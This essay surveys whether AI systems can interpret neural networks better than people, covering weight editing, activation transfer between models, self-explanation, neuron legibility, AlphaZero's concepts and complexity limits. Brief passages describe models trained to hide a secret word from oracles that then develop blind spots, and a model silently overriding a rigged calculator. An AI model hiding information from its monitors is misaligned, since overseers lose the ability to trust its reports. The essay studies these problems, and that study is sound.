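Astra's improvement to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, attracted the most attention. The model often failed problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, because it repeated itself until it ran out of space. This happened on 93 percent of the problems before Astra changed 131,072 of the model's weights, or 0.016 percent of the total, and on 33 percent afterward.

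*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Astra's prompt mentioned repetition as a possible problem. Astra confirmed the problem by running the model, then wrote a few pairs of short texts, with one repetitive text in each pair. The difference between the activations on the repetitive and non-repetitive texts gave it a direction associated with looping. It then changed the output weights of two layers so that they pushed the activations in the opposite direction.

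A neuron's output weights determine how much it adds to each number in the vector when it fires. Suppose the first number signals looping. A neuron with output weights of 3 and 1 and an activation of 2 adds 6 and 2. If an interpreter subtracts 4 from the first weight, the neuron adds −2 and 2 instead. When the neuron is silent, the edit has no effect. Wang, Hsu and colleagues show that Astra's edit amounts to a form of steering whose strength grows with the activations.

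Human researchers use this technique too, and Goedecke argues that a competent one would have done exactly what Astra did. A much simpler program can also do most of the search. According to *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry used a standard optimisation method to do the same job in a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights, though Astra's work had already shown what to look for.

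The jump from 7.9 to 48.1 percent also exaggerates what changed. Qwen's makers warn that the model tends to loop, and ship it with its long written reasoning switched off. In that mode, the unedited model scores between 44 and 52 percent, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). When Astra tried to improve a Gemma model that seldom loops, the Gemma model's score went from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. The Qwen result also varied between attempts, and nobody has explained why. With 25 practice runs instead of 50, Astra raised Qwen's score to only 14.1 percent.

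Astra's work on Qwen is therefore another example of the research agents described in the previous section. An AI chose a sensible method and carried it out alone, which Honnibal thinks models from a year or two earlier could not have done, but this does not show that the AI understood the 800 million weights by looking at them.

Astra also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch, and its Breakout network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for one that MIT's team had trained in the ordinary way. But Astra first thought of a procedure (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then expressed it in weights. Maier rightly treats this as programming, and a system that can write weights this way may still be unable to interpret those of a network it didn't write.

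### Whether networks share a format

If two networks represent things in similar ways, one might be able to use the other's activations without any description in between. Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford tested this in *Plato's Key* (2026) with 12 language models from eight families. They converted a vector from one model, the *donor*, to suit another, the *recipient*, and checked whether the recipient could use it.

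For instance, a recipient that reads "The capital of Germany is" normally continues with "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues replaced the recipient's vector for "Germany" with the donor's vector for "France". If the recipient then answered "Paris", the transfer had worked.

Two models may store the same facts in the same arrangement but turned in a different direction, like two maps of a town of which only one has north at the top. The conversion therefore consists of a rotation *R* (which may include a reflection) and a single change of scale *s*:

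converted vector = recipient's average + *s* × *R* × (donor's vector − donor's average)

Suppose the donor's average vector is (1, 1) and its vector for "France" is (3, 1). Subtracting the average gives (2, 0). If *R* is a quarter turn, this becomes (0, 2), and scaling by 1.5 makes it (0, 3). Adding the recipient's average of (5, 5) gives (5, 8). The real vectors have thousands of numbers, and Cheng and colleagues calculated the rotation from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew.

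Across 20 pairs of models, the recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41 percent of cases. Swapping in the recipient's own vector for "France" worked in 55 percent, so the donor's vector did about three-quarters as well. Random rotations and other controls worked at most 2.2 percent of the time. Converting from one model to a second and then to a third kept a median of 99 percent of the accuracy of converting directly from the first to the third.

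Transfers can work between models of different sizes. Those from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about a ninth as many weights, succeeded 38 percent of the time. This is mildly encouraging for an AI that has to examine a more capable one. But Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models could recall, such as capitals and authors, and an examiner is most likely to struggle with what it does not know. A plan or a motive may be harder to transfer than a concept like France.

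The study also tests whether the recipient can use the vector, but an interpreter must be able to explain it too. The recipient answered "Paris" without reporting what the vector contained or how it led to the answer, much as people use grammar they can't explain. Getting an explanation from a shared format still requires training a network to describe what it receives.

### Whether a network explains itself best

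In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did such training and asked which network makes the best explainer. The target, the model to be explained, was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They trained several models, including a copy of the target, to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had found in it. They then tested the explainers on features left out of the training and on whole activation vectors, a type of input the training had not included.

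| Explainer | Score on new features | Score on whole vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with an untrained conversion | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a conversion fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The first score is a judge model's rating, out of 100, of how well the descriptions match existing ones. The second is the kind of correlation score OpenAI used for neurons in 2023, multiplied by 100.

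Llama-3.1-70B is the stronger model, with almost nine times as many weights as the target, but its general ability did not make up for its different internal format, and it explained the target worse than the target's own copy did. The close relative did as well as the copy, so resemblance to the target helped, and being the same network added nothing measurable. Resemblance wasn't enough by itself, though. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 40.1 on descriptions of its own features, even when Li and colleagues counted the best of its five attempts.

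The last two rows of the table suggest that the larger model did worse partly because of how the target's vectors were converted. Both versions had to convert them to a different length. When Li and colleagues fitted this conversion before the main training, the score on whole vectors rose from 12.6 to 33.8. That agrees well with *Plato's Key*, and a better conversion might narrow the remaining gap of 16 points. A superhuman AI might therefore not need to resemble its target closely if it could work out how the target's vectors correspond to its own.

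Researchers have separately tested whether a model can predict its own *behaviour* better than an outsider can. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model, on the same data, to predict the first model's answers. If the first model predicts better, it may have *privileged access* to information about itself that the second lacks. They argued that models do have some privileged access, at least for simple questions.

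Later results have often been negative. In 2025, Song and colleagues asked models about grammar and found that a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how both models would respond if a prompt were changed. Each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other model predicted its own.

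These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' results because the experiments gave the models different information. Li and colleagues put the target's activations into the explainer, so a matching format helped. In the prediction experiments, the models learned from examples of behaviour, and any advantage had to come from knowing themselves. An AI may therefore learn a good deal about itself from its recorded activations and little from introspection.

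If an AI has a flaw that it tends not to mention, a reader made from the same AI may not mention it either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models trained to keep a particular word secret. The word never appeared in their replies, but an ordinary oracle could recover it from their activations. Oracles trained on these models' activations did worse and developed a blind spot for that word. Measurements inside these oracles showed that the word was often still there, even though the oracles did not say it.

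### Who can use a translation, and who can check it

People can use all of these tools, just as they can use agents that label neurons. A natural language autoencoder produces English descriptions so that people can read them, and human researchers used these descriptions to explain the Russian replies.

Part of an AI's advantage is that it can read every description. If each vector's description is 500 word fragments long, a 10,000-word transcript would produce about 5 million fragments, which would take a person about 250 hours to read. But people can hand that reading to an ordinary AI agent, as Anthropic's researchers did in the auditing game.

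A description that explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation between vectors loses the other 20 to 40 percent, some of which may have no name in any human language. An AI might avoid that loss by taking in the vector itself, as the recipients in *Plato's Key* did. Nobody has shown that the missing part matters for understanding, but if it does, people who depend on descriptions will miss it no matter how many agents they use.

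A translation may also be fluent but wrong, which is as much a problem for an AI as for anyone else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses to be tested by other means. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, a description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to one about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and pushed the model's activations along the difference. The model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme, and about half the time it switched to "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description had identified a real plan, though not a complete one.

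In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some of the descriptions referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. An independent method showed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the calculator. Without this check, someone who trusted the most alarming description would have accused the model of planning to deceive.

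An AI that took in activations directly could run such tests faster than people can, but it would still need to run them. Nothing in the output of the oracles with a blind spot showed that information was missing, and an AI could likewise believe it had understood a vector when it had missed something.

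## Whether stronger networks use concepts that humans can follow

An interpreter that can read a network's activations still needs the concepts they stand for. Suppose a neuron fires on the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Someone who has never heard of prime numbers can list everything the neuron has fired on, but can't tell whether it will fire on 91. Someone who knows about primes can describe it as a prime detector and predict its response to any number. If strong networks use concepts that people lack, human interpreters may often be limited to listing the inputs a neuron has fired on, while an AI that has those concepts can predict how the neuron will respond to new ones.

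### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected this to become a serious problem only once networks were stronger than people. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported after long discussions with Olah that he pictured legibility as a curve with four parts:

- *Very simple models* are easy to read. A formula for the price of a flat might add £5,000 for every square metre and subtract £1,000 for every year of age, and those two numbers are the whole explanation.
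- *Weak networks* are harder to read, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. A small image network with no room for a proper concept of a dog might look for a furry texture that also occurs in carpets.
- *Stronger networks*, up to about human level, have clearer concepts. Olah found InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, easier to understand than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012.
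- *Superhuman networks* have concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien", so people find them harder to follow again.

The curve sketches what Olah expected and is not based on measurements. Olah was also more optimistic than many safety researchers about networks up to human level. He thought that people willing to inspect every neuron could translate a whole network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. A fast reader would have an advantage with code that long, but a programmer could still follow any page of it. Alien concepts would be a different obstacle, because more time and staff do not help if nobody on the staff has the concept.

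Hubinger suspected that the final fall in legibility happens only because the reader is human. For a person working with capable AI assistants, legibility might keep rising or at least level off. On this view, legibility depends on the reader as well as the network, and it peaks at a higher network strength for a more capable reader. A superhuman AI might then read a superhuman network as easily as people read one near their own level. It would have this advantage over people only if strong networks use concepts that people lack, and only if the AI has those concepts or can learn them more easily than people can.

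### Image networks of different sizes

The rising part of the curve implies that newer and larger networks should be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine image networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). In each trial, a participant looked at pictures that excite one unit of a network strongly and pictures that excite it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would excite it more. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units.

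Participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If they always recognised the pattern for some units and guessed on the rest, 80 percent would mean they recognised it for 60 percent of the units. But scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder, so participants probably had only a rough idea of what many units respond to.

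None of the eight newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest seemed slightly harder. Neither larger networks nor more training pictures helped. This counts against the idea that stronger networks have clearer concepts, at least beyond InceptionV1. It is much weaker evidence about alien concepts, because learning to sort photographs into categories chosen by people does little to push a network toward concepts of its own. The test also relies on what a person can learn from a small set of pictures, and some clear concepts may be hard to convey that way.

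Cammarata has since gone back to InceptionV1 and blames its design for much of the trouble. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Designers of later networks made changes to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with those changes, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

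He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. In the small versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones several neurons each responded to a specific kind. This fits poorly with Olah's account of why weak networks are hard to read. A small network may have broader concepts rather than more confused ones, since "car" is as clear a concept as "convertible".

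The most famous illegible neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. An interpreter could test this by showing the network a V without a cat or a car. If Cammarata is right, the neuron was detecting a concept humans can understand but had described in the wrong terms.

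Both studies found that size makes little difference in image networks, but they differ on how legible the networks are. Zimmermann and colleagues compared each participant's choice with the unit's real response, so their measure does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as legible. Cammarata's figure is one expert's judgment after months of studying the networks, which may reveal more but is harder for others to check. Running the harder version of the picture test on Cammarata's retrained networks would help settle the disagreement.

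### Neurons in language models

Language models show a similar pattern, and the evidence for it is better. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, 90 percent of *poles*, the positive and negative sides of neurons, have one main job. About another 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. By contrast, a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model scored how well a person could interpret each neuron, and the median neuron got 0 points out of 14.

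Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for the interpreter to ignore it. One neuron fires most strongly on text about the *Titanic* and more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated jobs, but on a closer look it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The analysis had missed this because it covered only the words before each activation.

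He explains most of the remaining odd mixtures by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and, during training, adds related patterns that lead to further ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An interpreter who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated, but copies of the network saved during training show how one led to the next.

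A clever reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so this explanation may let us call any of a neuron's jobs "related". Watching how the neuron develops reduces this risk, since the chain then has to match the order in which the jobs appeared. Another safeguard would be to mix in false pairs, each made of jobs from two different neurons, and see how often a judge calls those related too.

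Shone and Dunlap avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron can respond to two unrelated subjects without causing confusion if it contributes only one concept at a time. If it added "cat" and "mortgage" together whenever it fired, later layers would have to filter out the one that didn't apply. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

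They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers to check what the outputs did. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a person or an AI can learn one vocabulary for much of the network instead of a new one for each layer.

If 1 percent of the 286,000 neurons per word that inneratom-ai counted in the largest Gemma 3 model made two unrelated contributions, there would be 2,860 such neurons for every word. An interpreter could still look for a few thousand known exceptions. That approach would fail if every neuron were a random mixture, because there would be no regular pattern to start from.

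These results make it likely that present language models use mostly human concepts. This is to be expected, because they learned from human writing, and predicting it requires many of the concepts people use. The methods also favour human concepts, since every description is in English. An alien concept would probably turn up among the neurons that nobody understands yet, or under an English label that only roughly fits. In a model with as many neurons as Qwen3-8B, 2 to 4 percent of the poles would be 18,000 to 35,000 poles.

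### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions when it came out in October 2026, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Newsroom America's article also reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

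Potts was right at the time to call the essay a hunch, and Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. That criticism is somewhat weaker now, because Tigges and colleagues published measurements in November, and Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result at Anthropic with a different method.

Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things, so they need not conflict. Each neuron in Qwen3-8B has 12,288 weights of its own, which take up about 24,600 bytes. A 20-word description of the neuron takes up about 120 bytes, or half a percent of that. Much of what the description omits may be unimportant, but it also omits the exact strengths of the neuron's responses and its effects on thousands of other neurons. A correct description can therefore leave out nearly everything that someone would need to reproduce the neuron's behaviour.

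A low figure is reasonable by ARC's standard of a complete account, even if every neuron has a good label. Cammarata mostly asks whether neurons can be labeled at all, which many researchers had doubted. Someone who knows 90 percent of the words in a legal contract is much more likely to understand it than someone who knows 2 percent, but may still misread every clause.

Cammarata accepts part of the criticism. He says that some readers have taken his claims too far, that the essay does not offer a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. That question is also relevant to alien concepts, because familiar parts can combine into something unfamiliar, as they did in the network that learned clock arithmetic.

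### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

To find out whether strong networks use non-human concepts, researchers need a network that is clearly better than people at something. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any human player. Even so, McGrath and colleagues could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). Many of these concepts became predictable at about the stage of training when its knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

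Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They first checked whether such concepts might exist by comparing the network's activations on its own games with its activations on grandmasters' games. In two of the network's late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions, even though the positions themselves varied in fewer.

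They then searched for individual concepts in three steps:

1. *Find a direction.* AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took a continuation that it preferred and others that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations at each step. They then calculated a direction *v* that was stronger in the preferred continuation throughout.
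2. *Check that it can be learned.* They collected other positions that fit the direction and trained a weaker "student" network on AlphaZero's moves there. They kept the concept only if this training helped the student in further positions of the same kind.
3. *Check that it is new.* They kept the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than patterns from human games could.

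If *z⁺* is the activation vector at some step of the preferred continuation and *z⁻* is the one at the same step of a rejected continuation, the direction has to satisfy

*v* · *z⁺* ≥ *v* · *z⁻*

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the preferred continuation gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and a rejected one gives (1, 3) and then (2, 5). The direction (1, 0) passes, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the first step. Among the directions that pass, the method prefers those with few numbers other than zero, so that each concept contains as little irrelevant information as possible.

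*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 version of the study, reports that the check on learning removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts and the check on novelty removed 27.1 percent of the rest. At those rates, about 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the first check, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

In one example, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king. Most strong players would press the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, though they say such labels oversimplify.

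Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles. According to the 2023 version of the paper, their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, an average of about 22.

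The samples are small, so a rise of 25 points in a set of 12 puzzles is only three more correct answers. A player who solves a third of the puzzles and learns nothing could easily score 15 or 20 points higher or lower on a second set by luck. But luck alone would raise all four scores less than one time in 16. The published version cautiously says that the results "suggest an improvement".

The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero avoids the natural move, a player might start to distrust natural moves in every puzzle. A study could control for this by teaching some players from AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, then giving everyone the same test. Still, the grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood many of the plans, though they did not grasp one of the concepts in the 2023 version.

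### How alien the concepts were

The concepts were new mainly in how AlphaZero combined familiar ideas and when it applied them. Human players learn early which considerations matter in which positions, such as attacking when the enemy king is weak. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero plays more flexibly because it never picked up these habits. A grandmaster already understands retreating the queen and regrouping, and only has to learn that they are worth the time in a position that seems to call for an attack.

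A concept that isn't built from familiar ideas might be much harder to learn. This study would probably have missed such a concept, because it kept only those that a weaker network could learn from examples. Some of the 97.6 percent it discarded may have been meaningless directions, but others may have been real concepts that were too advanced for the weaker network. People can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the experiment doesn't show what share.

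Learning a network's new concepts takes expertise and time. Schut and colleagues needed some of the best players in the world, because a beginner would not have seen the point of AlphaZero's plans. If a network had 10,000 new concepts and an expert needed one working day for each, the expert would need about 44 years. An AI could divide the concepts among its copies, and a copy that had learned a concept could pass its trained weights on to the others, whereas grandmasters have to teach one another.

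The grandmasters learned to use the concepts and became better at predicting what AlphaZero would play in certain positions, but nobody asked them to explain how it arrives at its moves by tracing the calculation through its layers. Knowing the concepts is still useful to an interpreter. Someone who has learned the queen manoeuvre can guess what a neuron that fires before it may be doing, which would be harder for someone who thinks the move is a blunder.

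### Whether another AI would share the concepts

The student networks also learned AlphaZero's concepts, but they were earlier versions of AlphaZero, so an AI with a different design and training might not have found these concepts by itself or learned them as easily.

McGrath and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that it might. People and AlphaZero arrived at many of the same ideas separately, presumably because the rules of chess make those ideas useful for winning. If players this different share so many ideas, two strong programs may well share more. The transfers between language models in *Plato's Key* also suggest that different networks can arrange the same facts in similar ways, though people know those facts too.

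A study of another chess network seems to point the other way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested whether six human concepts, such as control of the centre and a knight on a strong advanced square, could be detected in its activations. Their best method was about 80 to 85 percent accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 its accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65 percent. Guessing would give roughly 50 percent.

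The drop in accuracy shows that these six concepts become harder to find in the deeper layers, but it doesn't show that other concepts have replaced them. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations, and they may be right. But a network also doesn't need to keep information it has finished using, so a late layer might represent "move the knight to e5" without still recording why. The early layers, meanwhile, are close to a plain list of where the pieces stand, and a good method could work out a human concept from that list even if the network never used the concept.

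Methods fitted to ordinary chess recognised the network's concepts less well in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. For knights on strong squares, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. But the network plays Chess960 at closer to an amateur level, so the drop looks more like a sign of memorised patterns than of superhuman ideas. A confused concept and an alien one can look the same to someone who understands neither, but one way to tell them apart is to check whether the network still performs well where its concept seems strange.

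Whether an AI shares a network's concepts probably depends on what each can do. An AI that surpasses people at science but plays mediocre chess would have to learn AlphaZero's ideas much as the grandmasters did, though it could practise on far more examples. It would have an easier time understanding a language model that had learned from similar text and worked on similar problems. joshc's suggestion that AI minds might "think" in the same language is most plausible for such a pair. The evidence for alien concepts is also weakest for language models, because today's models appear to use so many human ones.

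An interpreter can know a concept and still not recognise it in a network. Mathematicians had used Fourier transforms for about two centuries before anyone found one in a network that does clock arithmetic. The researchers who found it already knew the idea, but they still had to work out that a set of unlabelled numbers represented it.

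## Mathematical limits that apply to any interpreter

Finding a known idea in a list of unlabelled weights is partly a search problem, and mathematicians have proved results about such searches that apply to any searcher. They have also proved limits on how short an exact explanation can be and on how well a system can predict itself. If limits like these cause most of the difficulty of interpretability, Salib is right, and even a superhuman AI would have little advantage over people.

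### Doubling with every part

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) contains a toy network with six parts. The network takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts send a 1.

| Part | What it sends |
|---|---|
| 1 | y |
| 2 and 3 | x |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x and y differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 always agree with each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so neither pair changes whether the number of 1s is odd. The output is therefore always y, which part 1 could produce alone.

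An interpreter who doesn't know this has to search for the smallest circuit that does the network's job. A candidate circuit either includes a part or leaves it out, so each additional part doubles the number of candidates. Six parts give 64 candidates, and 300 parts give more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. For the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, the number of candidates has about 133,000 digits.

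Each part added to a network doubles the number of possible circuits, so even a much faster interpreter can exhaustively search only somewhat larger networks. If people could try every circuit in a network with 40 parts, an AI a million times faster could do the same for 60 parts in about the same time, since 20 doublings multiply the work by about a million.

A search through a huge number of candidates can be easy if there is a shortcut. Twenty books can be arranged on a shelf in more than two billion billion orders, yet a person can alphabetise them in a few minutes. The obvious shortcut for circuits is to remove each part in turn and leave it out if the output stays correct. In the toy network, this removes only part 6. Removing any one of the other five breaks the network, so all five look essential, although the network still works if four of them are removed together.

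### Questions with no known shortcut

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in *P* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. A yes-or-no question is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a proof that someone could check that quickly.

Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone could check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every one. The general problem, for groups of any size, is *NP-complete*, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly (the class NP).

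*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies several questions that people might ask about a model's decision. Suppose a journal uses software to accept or reject papers based on yes-or-no facts, such as whether a paper has more than ten pages. A rejected author might want to know the fewest facts that would have to change for the paper to be accepted, or the fewest that guarantee a rejection whatever the other facts are.

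| Question | Single neuron | Decision tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* facts change the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer facts guarantee it? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible papers with these facts does the software accept? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

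*coNP* contains questions where a "no" answer, rather than a "yes" as in NP, has a proof that is quick to check. For example, one accepted paper with the same facts shows that those facts don't guarantee rejection. *Σ₂ᵖ* contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where even checking a proposed choice may be slow. *#P* contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, where each solution is quick to check. Researchers widely believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP and that #P is harder still.

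A single neuron is easier to understand than a network because its inputs can be ranked by weight. For example, a neuron might have weights 5, 3 and 1 and fire when its total reaches 6. If all three inputs are 1, the two with the largest weights add up to 8, which guarantees that the neuron fires, while the largest alone does not. Checking the inputs in order of weight avoids having to try every combination. In a network, the importance of one input depends on the others, so no such ranking exists in general.

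Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, did the same for circuits inside a network. Deciding whether some circuit of at most *k* parts gives the network's answer on one particular input is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a candidate by running it. Deciding whether a circuit that size agrees with the network on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Running a candidate on every input takes only four runs for the toy network, but about 10³⁰ for a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of guaranteed approximation.

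### Which of these limits might still fall

Barceló et al. and Adolfi et al. proved which complexity classes these questions belong to. The conclusion that no method can answer them quickly in every case depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof by human or machine. The recent proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about algebra, doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP.

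Some results need stronger assumptions. Barceló and colleagues concluded that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, assuming that a certain hierarchy of problems does not collapse. Adolfi and colleagues found that many circuit searches stay hard even when features such as the network's depth are limited, assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. In the Facebook example, this second assumption means that no method can find groups of *k* mutual friends in time that grows with the same power of the number of users for every *k*. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that this assumption also fails if P = NP.

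AI has already removed one supposed limit of this kind. The exponential time hypothesis of 1999 concerned an NP-complete puzzle called 3-SAT, in which one has to choose "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that the time required must multiply by at least some fixed factor with each added variable. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 a method whose time grows more slowly than that:

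time ≤ 2 to the power of *c* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*, for some constant *c*

(times a factor that matters much less). The last fraction shrinks as *n* grows, but extremely slowly, and Fortnow predicts that the method will never beat the solvers already in use.

Complexity theorists are now looking for replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes an older hypothesis, from 1990, that is still plausible, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) starts from the assumption in its title. A limit that depends on a conjecture may turn out not to exist, but the limits on compression and self-prediction are theorems, so they hold for any interpreter.

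### Whether a short explanation exists

Even an interpreter with unlimited time can't find a short explanation if there is none. There are eight strings of three bits (000, 001, 010 and so on) but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string. If every description stands for one string, at least one of the eight has no shorter description. Of the strings of any given length, fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself.

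*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies a counting argument to models. At most 2^(*k*+1) − 1 functions have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. A model that gives a yes-or-no answer from 20 yes-or-no facts needs an answer for each of 1,048,576 combinations of facts, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible models. Fewer than one in 2^48,000 of them can be described in a million bits or fewer. For nearly all of them, an exact explanation would be almost as long as a list of all the answers.

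The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it exactly. Rao proves that any explanation significantly shorter than this must be wrong on some inputs. That is almost true by definition, and it doesn't establish whether those inputs matter. For example, "the network picks the smaller number" is shorter than a description of the ten-weight network that covers ties, and it is wrong only about ties. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so an interpreter that has found a good explanation may never know whether a shorter one exists.

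Trained networks don't seem to be like random strings. Bakhtiarifard and Wilson (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, rounded networks' weights to a small set of values and estimated how short a program could produce them. The estimates fell as the networks learned and rose when the networks overfitted, that is, when they began to memorise their training examples. The estimates also rose with the amount of training data. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) reviews earlier work that found substantial redundancy in trained weights. But a network can be highly redundant and still have no explanation that a person could read. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-8B takes up 16 gigabytes. If half of that were redundant, the rest would still fill more than 10,000 long books.

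Only an AI could use an explanation of that length, so here the same mathematical limit leaves the two interpreters in very different positions.

Some of what a language model learns can't be compressed. A thousand random seven-digit phone numbers contain about 23,000 bits of information, however a network stores them. An interpreter could still explain how the network looks up a number without reciting the whole list.

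A short description of a network can also fail to explain it. AlphaZero trained without human games, so rerunning its training program with the same random choices, on hardware that repeated every step exactly, would produce the same weights. The program is far shorter than the weights, but a grandmaster who read it would not learn why AlphaZero retreats its queen. An interpreter needs an explanation that makes the network's behaviour easier to work out, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long a description takes to use.

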